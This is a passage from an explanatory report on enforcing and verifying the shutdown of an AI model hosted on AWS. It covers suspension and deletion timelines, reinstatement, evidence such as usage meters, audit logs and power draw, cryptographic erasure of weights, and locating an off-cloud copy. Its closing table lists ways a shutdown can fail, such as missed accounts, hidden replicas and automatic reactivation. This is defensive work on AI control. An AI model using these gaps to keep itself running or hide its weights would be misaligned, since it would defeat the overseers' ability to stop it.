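| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage during the suspension | Locked | Locked | The owner can read and delete it |
| Day 30, 11 February | AWS closes the account | Still suspended | Still disabled, or already deleted |
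| Day 90, 12 April | Deletion starts | Still suspended | Deleted at the latest |
| Deletion of the account's contents | From 12 April or 12 May | Marked about 12 October, complete about 11 November, buckets sooner | Between 13 January and 12 April |
| Last traces gone | No published date | About April 2028 | About 11 July 2027 |

An investigator who arrived in May would probably find everything at Google and nothing at Azure. At AWS, what the investigator found could depend on which of the two dates applied.

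### If the account comes back on day 20

Suppose the customer gets the main account back on Monday 1 February. If AWS had suspended it over an unpaid bill, paying in full by credit card would reactivate the services automatically, usually within a few minutes. A customer who pays another way has to contact support, according to AWS. After a suspension for misuse, the customer has to ask for reinstatement, and AWS may email questions before deciding.

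The disks, snapshots and buckets come back with all eight copies of the weights. The servers were stopped by an ordinary command, so somebody probably has to start them. Each then loads 1 TB from its own disk. If the disks can deliver 1 GB a second, this takes

1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per second = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes,

and all four servers can load at the same time. The model could therefore be back at full capacity within half an hour of reactivation, although AWS warns that it can take up to 24 hours for every service in a reopened account to work. The owner would then have thirteen usable copies. The fourteenth would stay locked unless AWS also reinstated the second account.

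Work that was in memory on 12 January is lost, as is anything that somebody deleted in the meantime. AWS says in its guidance for the US government cloud that reopening an account restores only what nobody had terminated. If the official had asked AWS to terminate the servers instead of stopping them, the customer could still load the weights from the buckets, but would first have to set up new servers, which would delay the model's return.

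Reinstatement also lets the owner delete things again, so investigators who planned to collect evidence shortly before day 90 may find that the owner deleted it on day 20.

### Whether the machines stopped

No single record shows that a termination worked, and the provider holds most of the useful ones.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance status | The provider | Whether each listed server is on or off | Servers missing from the list |
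| Usage meters | The provider; the customer sees the bills | How many hours each server ran | What the server was computing |
| Network traffic | The provider, and the customer if it turned on logging | Whether a machine communicated, and how much | Work that needs no connection |
| Power draw | The data centre's operator | Whether a building or a separately metered server is off | Whose work a running server is doing |
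| Audit logs | The provider, and whoever owns the bucket they go to | Who gave which command, and when | What happened inside a machine |
| On-site inspection | The operator and its inspectors | Whether a particular physical server is off | Copies anywhere else |

Instance status is the quickest thing to check, but during a suspension probably only AWS can check it, because the customer's commands fail. AWS should report the status of each instance in both regions, listed by instance ID.

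Usage meters are a good cross-check, because the provider relies on them to get paid. If the four servers stop at 10:00 UTC on 12 January, their total for the month should be

4 × (11 days × 24 hours + 10 hours) = 1,096 server-hours.

Four servers running all month would use 2,976 hours. One server left on would add 470 hours to the expected total, an obvious difference. The official should ask for the usage records rather than the invoice, which comes weeks later and may leave out suspended time or include prepaid commitments.

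Network records are better at showing that something is still running than at showing that it has stopped. Any outgoing connection from one of the four servers after 10:10 means the server is on. If there are no such connections, the server may be off, or it may be working on local files behind a blocked connection.

### Power and inspection

Most research on physically proving a shutdown concerns treaties between countries. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe two methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. An operator can cut power to a whole data centre, which outsiders can check from its power draw and what they know of its backup generators, or possibly by thermal imaging. The operator can instead unplug only the AI servers, which inspectors or cameras can confirm. Scher and Thiergart note that one simple way to show that chips are idle is to take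 them out of the racks and stack them on a table.

These methods work poorly in a rented cloud. Once AWS has stopped a customer's server, it can rent the hardware to somebody else, so the same GPUs may be drawing full power an hour later for an innocent reason. An official who wants physical proof has to ask AWS to keep those machines out of service, which costs AWS money.

The building's electricity meter doesn't help check the result either, because the two servers in one region draw too little power. They use about 10 kW each, and their combined 20 kW is 0.2% of the load of a 10 MW data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a site's actual power draw with what its declared chips should use, but they expect this to be difficult where old and new chips, or AI and other chips, share a building, as they do in most large cloud data centres.

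Inspection also has to continue, because a single visit on 12 January would not show what happened on 13 January. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require countries to power off any AI chips whose use nobody can adequately verify. Inspectors or another approved method would then keep checking that the chips stayed off.

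*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because the operator of a monitored site can cut the power to every chip from one point. That would be far too drastic a way to stop one customer's four servers.

### Whether the logs are complete

Audit logs can cover the whole period from the order to the deletion if somebody set them up properly beforehand. According to AWS, a trail that delivers to a bucket in another account can record the closed account's final activity, including the deletion of whatever was left. This is probably the best evidence of deletion anyone can get without asking AWS, although the records still come from AWS's own systems.

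In the example, the second account would be a bad place for that bucket because AWS closes it on the same day as the main account. An account belonging to a regulator or an outside auditor would be better.

Customers can also turn on log file validation. AWS then sends an hourly digest showing whether it created any logs, so an investigator can tell an hour without logged activity from one with a missing log file.

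Without a trail, the only record is the default 90-day history of management commands, which AWS shows for one region at a time. On 12 April that history would go back only to 12 January, the day of the suspension, so it would no longer cover the weeks before, when somebody might have copied the weights. AWS also permanently deletes any log groups and event data stores inside the closed account.

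AWS never reuses the ID number of a permanently closed account, so an old log entry with that number always refers to the same customer.

*NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Reference Architecture*, by Herman, Iorga and colleagues, is guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on preparing for this kind of work. It aims for what NIST calls forensic readiness, the ability to collect digital evidence quickly and cheaply by dealing with known obstacles in advance. For the example deployment, that would mean having an outside log bucket, a current list of accounts and the digital fingerprints of the weight files before anything goes wrong. A customer who is the suspect can't be relied on to prepare any of this, so the provider may have to.

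### Whether the data is gone

NIST's guideline on erasing storage sets a more demanding standard than a failed request for a file. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, define sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". In the July draft of the guideline, which NIST finalised that September, they distinguished three methods:

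- clearing, which typically means overwriting the data through the device's normal commands, and protects against simple recovery;
- purging, which defeats even a well-equipped laboratory but can leave the device usable;
- destroying the device.

A cloud customer has no access to the physical drives, so it cannot do most of this itself. Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote that cryptographic erase, which means destroying the encryption keys, may be the only viable option for cloud storage. Cryptographic erase typically takes a fraction of a second.

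For this to work, the customer must have encrypted the data before first storing it, and the destruction must include backup keys and any keys that a third party holds. In the example, the disks, snapshots and buckets are in two regions and two accounts and may use several keys, so an official should ask for a list of the keys. After AWS closes an account, it keeps the keys that encrypt the customer's audit trails. If the customer also used one of those keys for the weights, nobody should count that key as destroyed.

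The guideline separates verification from validation. Verification checks that the erasing process finished without errors, while validation checks whether the data that mattered is gone. If AWS correctly erased all four attached disks but overlooked a snapshot, the erasure would pass verification and should fail validation.

Chandramouli and Hibbard also recommend a certificate for each erased piece of storage. It gives the serial number, the method and tool, how the result was checked, and the names and signatures of the people responsible. Its main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that it shows only that a particular item was erased, so a copy could remain on storage the organisation has lost track of.

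A certificate for every drive is also unrealistic at a company like AWS, where many customers may share the same drives. A signed record of the key destruction would be more practical. It should include each key's name, when AWS destroyed it, and confirmation that no backup exists.

According to NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* announcement, the final guideline covers how to establish trust in a vendor's erasing methods and when it may be acceptable for someone outside the storage system to manage the keys. It leaves most of the technical detail to other standards, mainly IEEE 2883. *Storage Security Shake Up*, a presentation from the storage industry association SNIA, lists a companion standard for cloud and virtual storage as still under development. An official may therefore have to write the exact requirements into the order.

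### Looking for the copy on the customer's own server

None of these checks covers the fourteenth copy, and a search from outside has almost no chance of finding it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. They cite a program that identified every such site in its sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 of those GPUs fits in a 12-metre container and uses about as much electricity as any one of millions of ordinary businesses. The customer's server would draw about a tenth as much as that site even while running the model. If it only stores the weights, it may look like any other office computer.

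Witnesses and records are more promising. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblower programmes and records of who has owned each chip could still work when the computing is spread over many small sites. For a single server, investigators can interview the engineers, check the company's accounts for the purchase, and search old network records for a transfer of about 1 TB. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Perhaps only two or three people know about this server, and officials who need their help should speak to them before they have reason to hide it.

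### Common failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody missed an account | The model still answers, perhaps more slowly, or the company's card shows charges from an unlisted account | Suspend that account, then search its logs for others |
| A machine is unreachable but running | Server-hours keep rising after the recorded stop, or the machine still makes outgoing connections | Ask the provider to stop that server by its identification number |
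| Logs disappeared before anyone copied them | Hourly digests stop or refer to missing files, or the event history begins after the incident | Ask the provider what it still has, and collect the logs of companies the system contacted |
| The account came back automatically | A payment, followed within minutes by a change from "suspended" to active and new server charges | Suspend it again on security grounds |
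| A replica is outside the account | A replication setting names another account, or about 1 TB went to an unfamiliar address | Lock that account, or get a court order for whoever holds the copy |
| Software replaced a stopped server | A server appears with a new identification number and a start time after the order | Turn off automatic scaling and stop the new server |

An unreachable machine is the easiest of these to mistake for success, as the Railway outage showed. A test from outside is still worth doing because it can reveal a missed account, but the official should declare the model off only when the provider's usage records also show that it has stopped.

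The automatic return is the most urgent, since a weekly check could detect it six days late. The official should ask AWS for an alert whenever the account's status changes and keep it in place until the closure is permanent.
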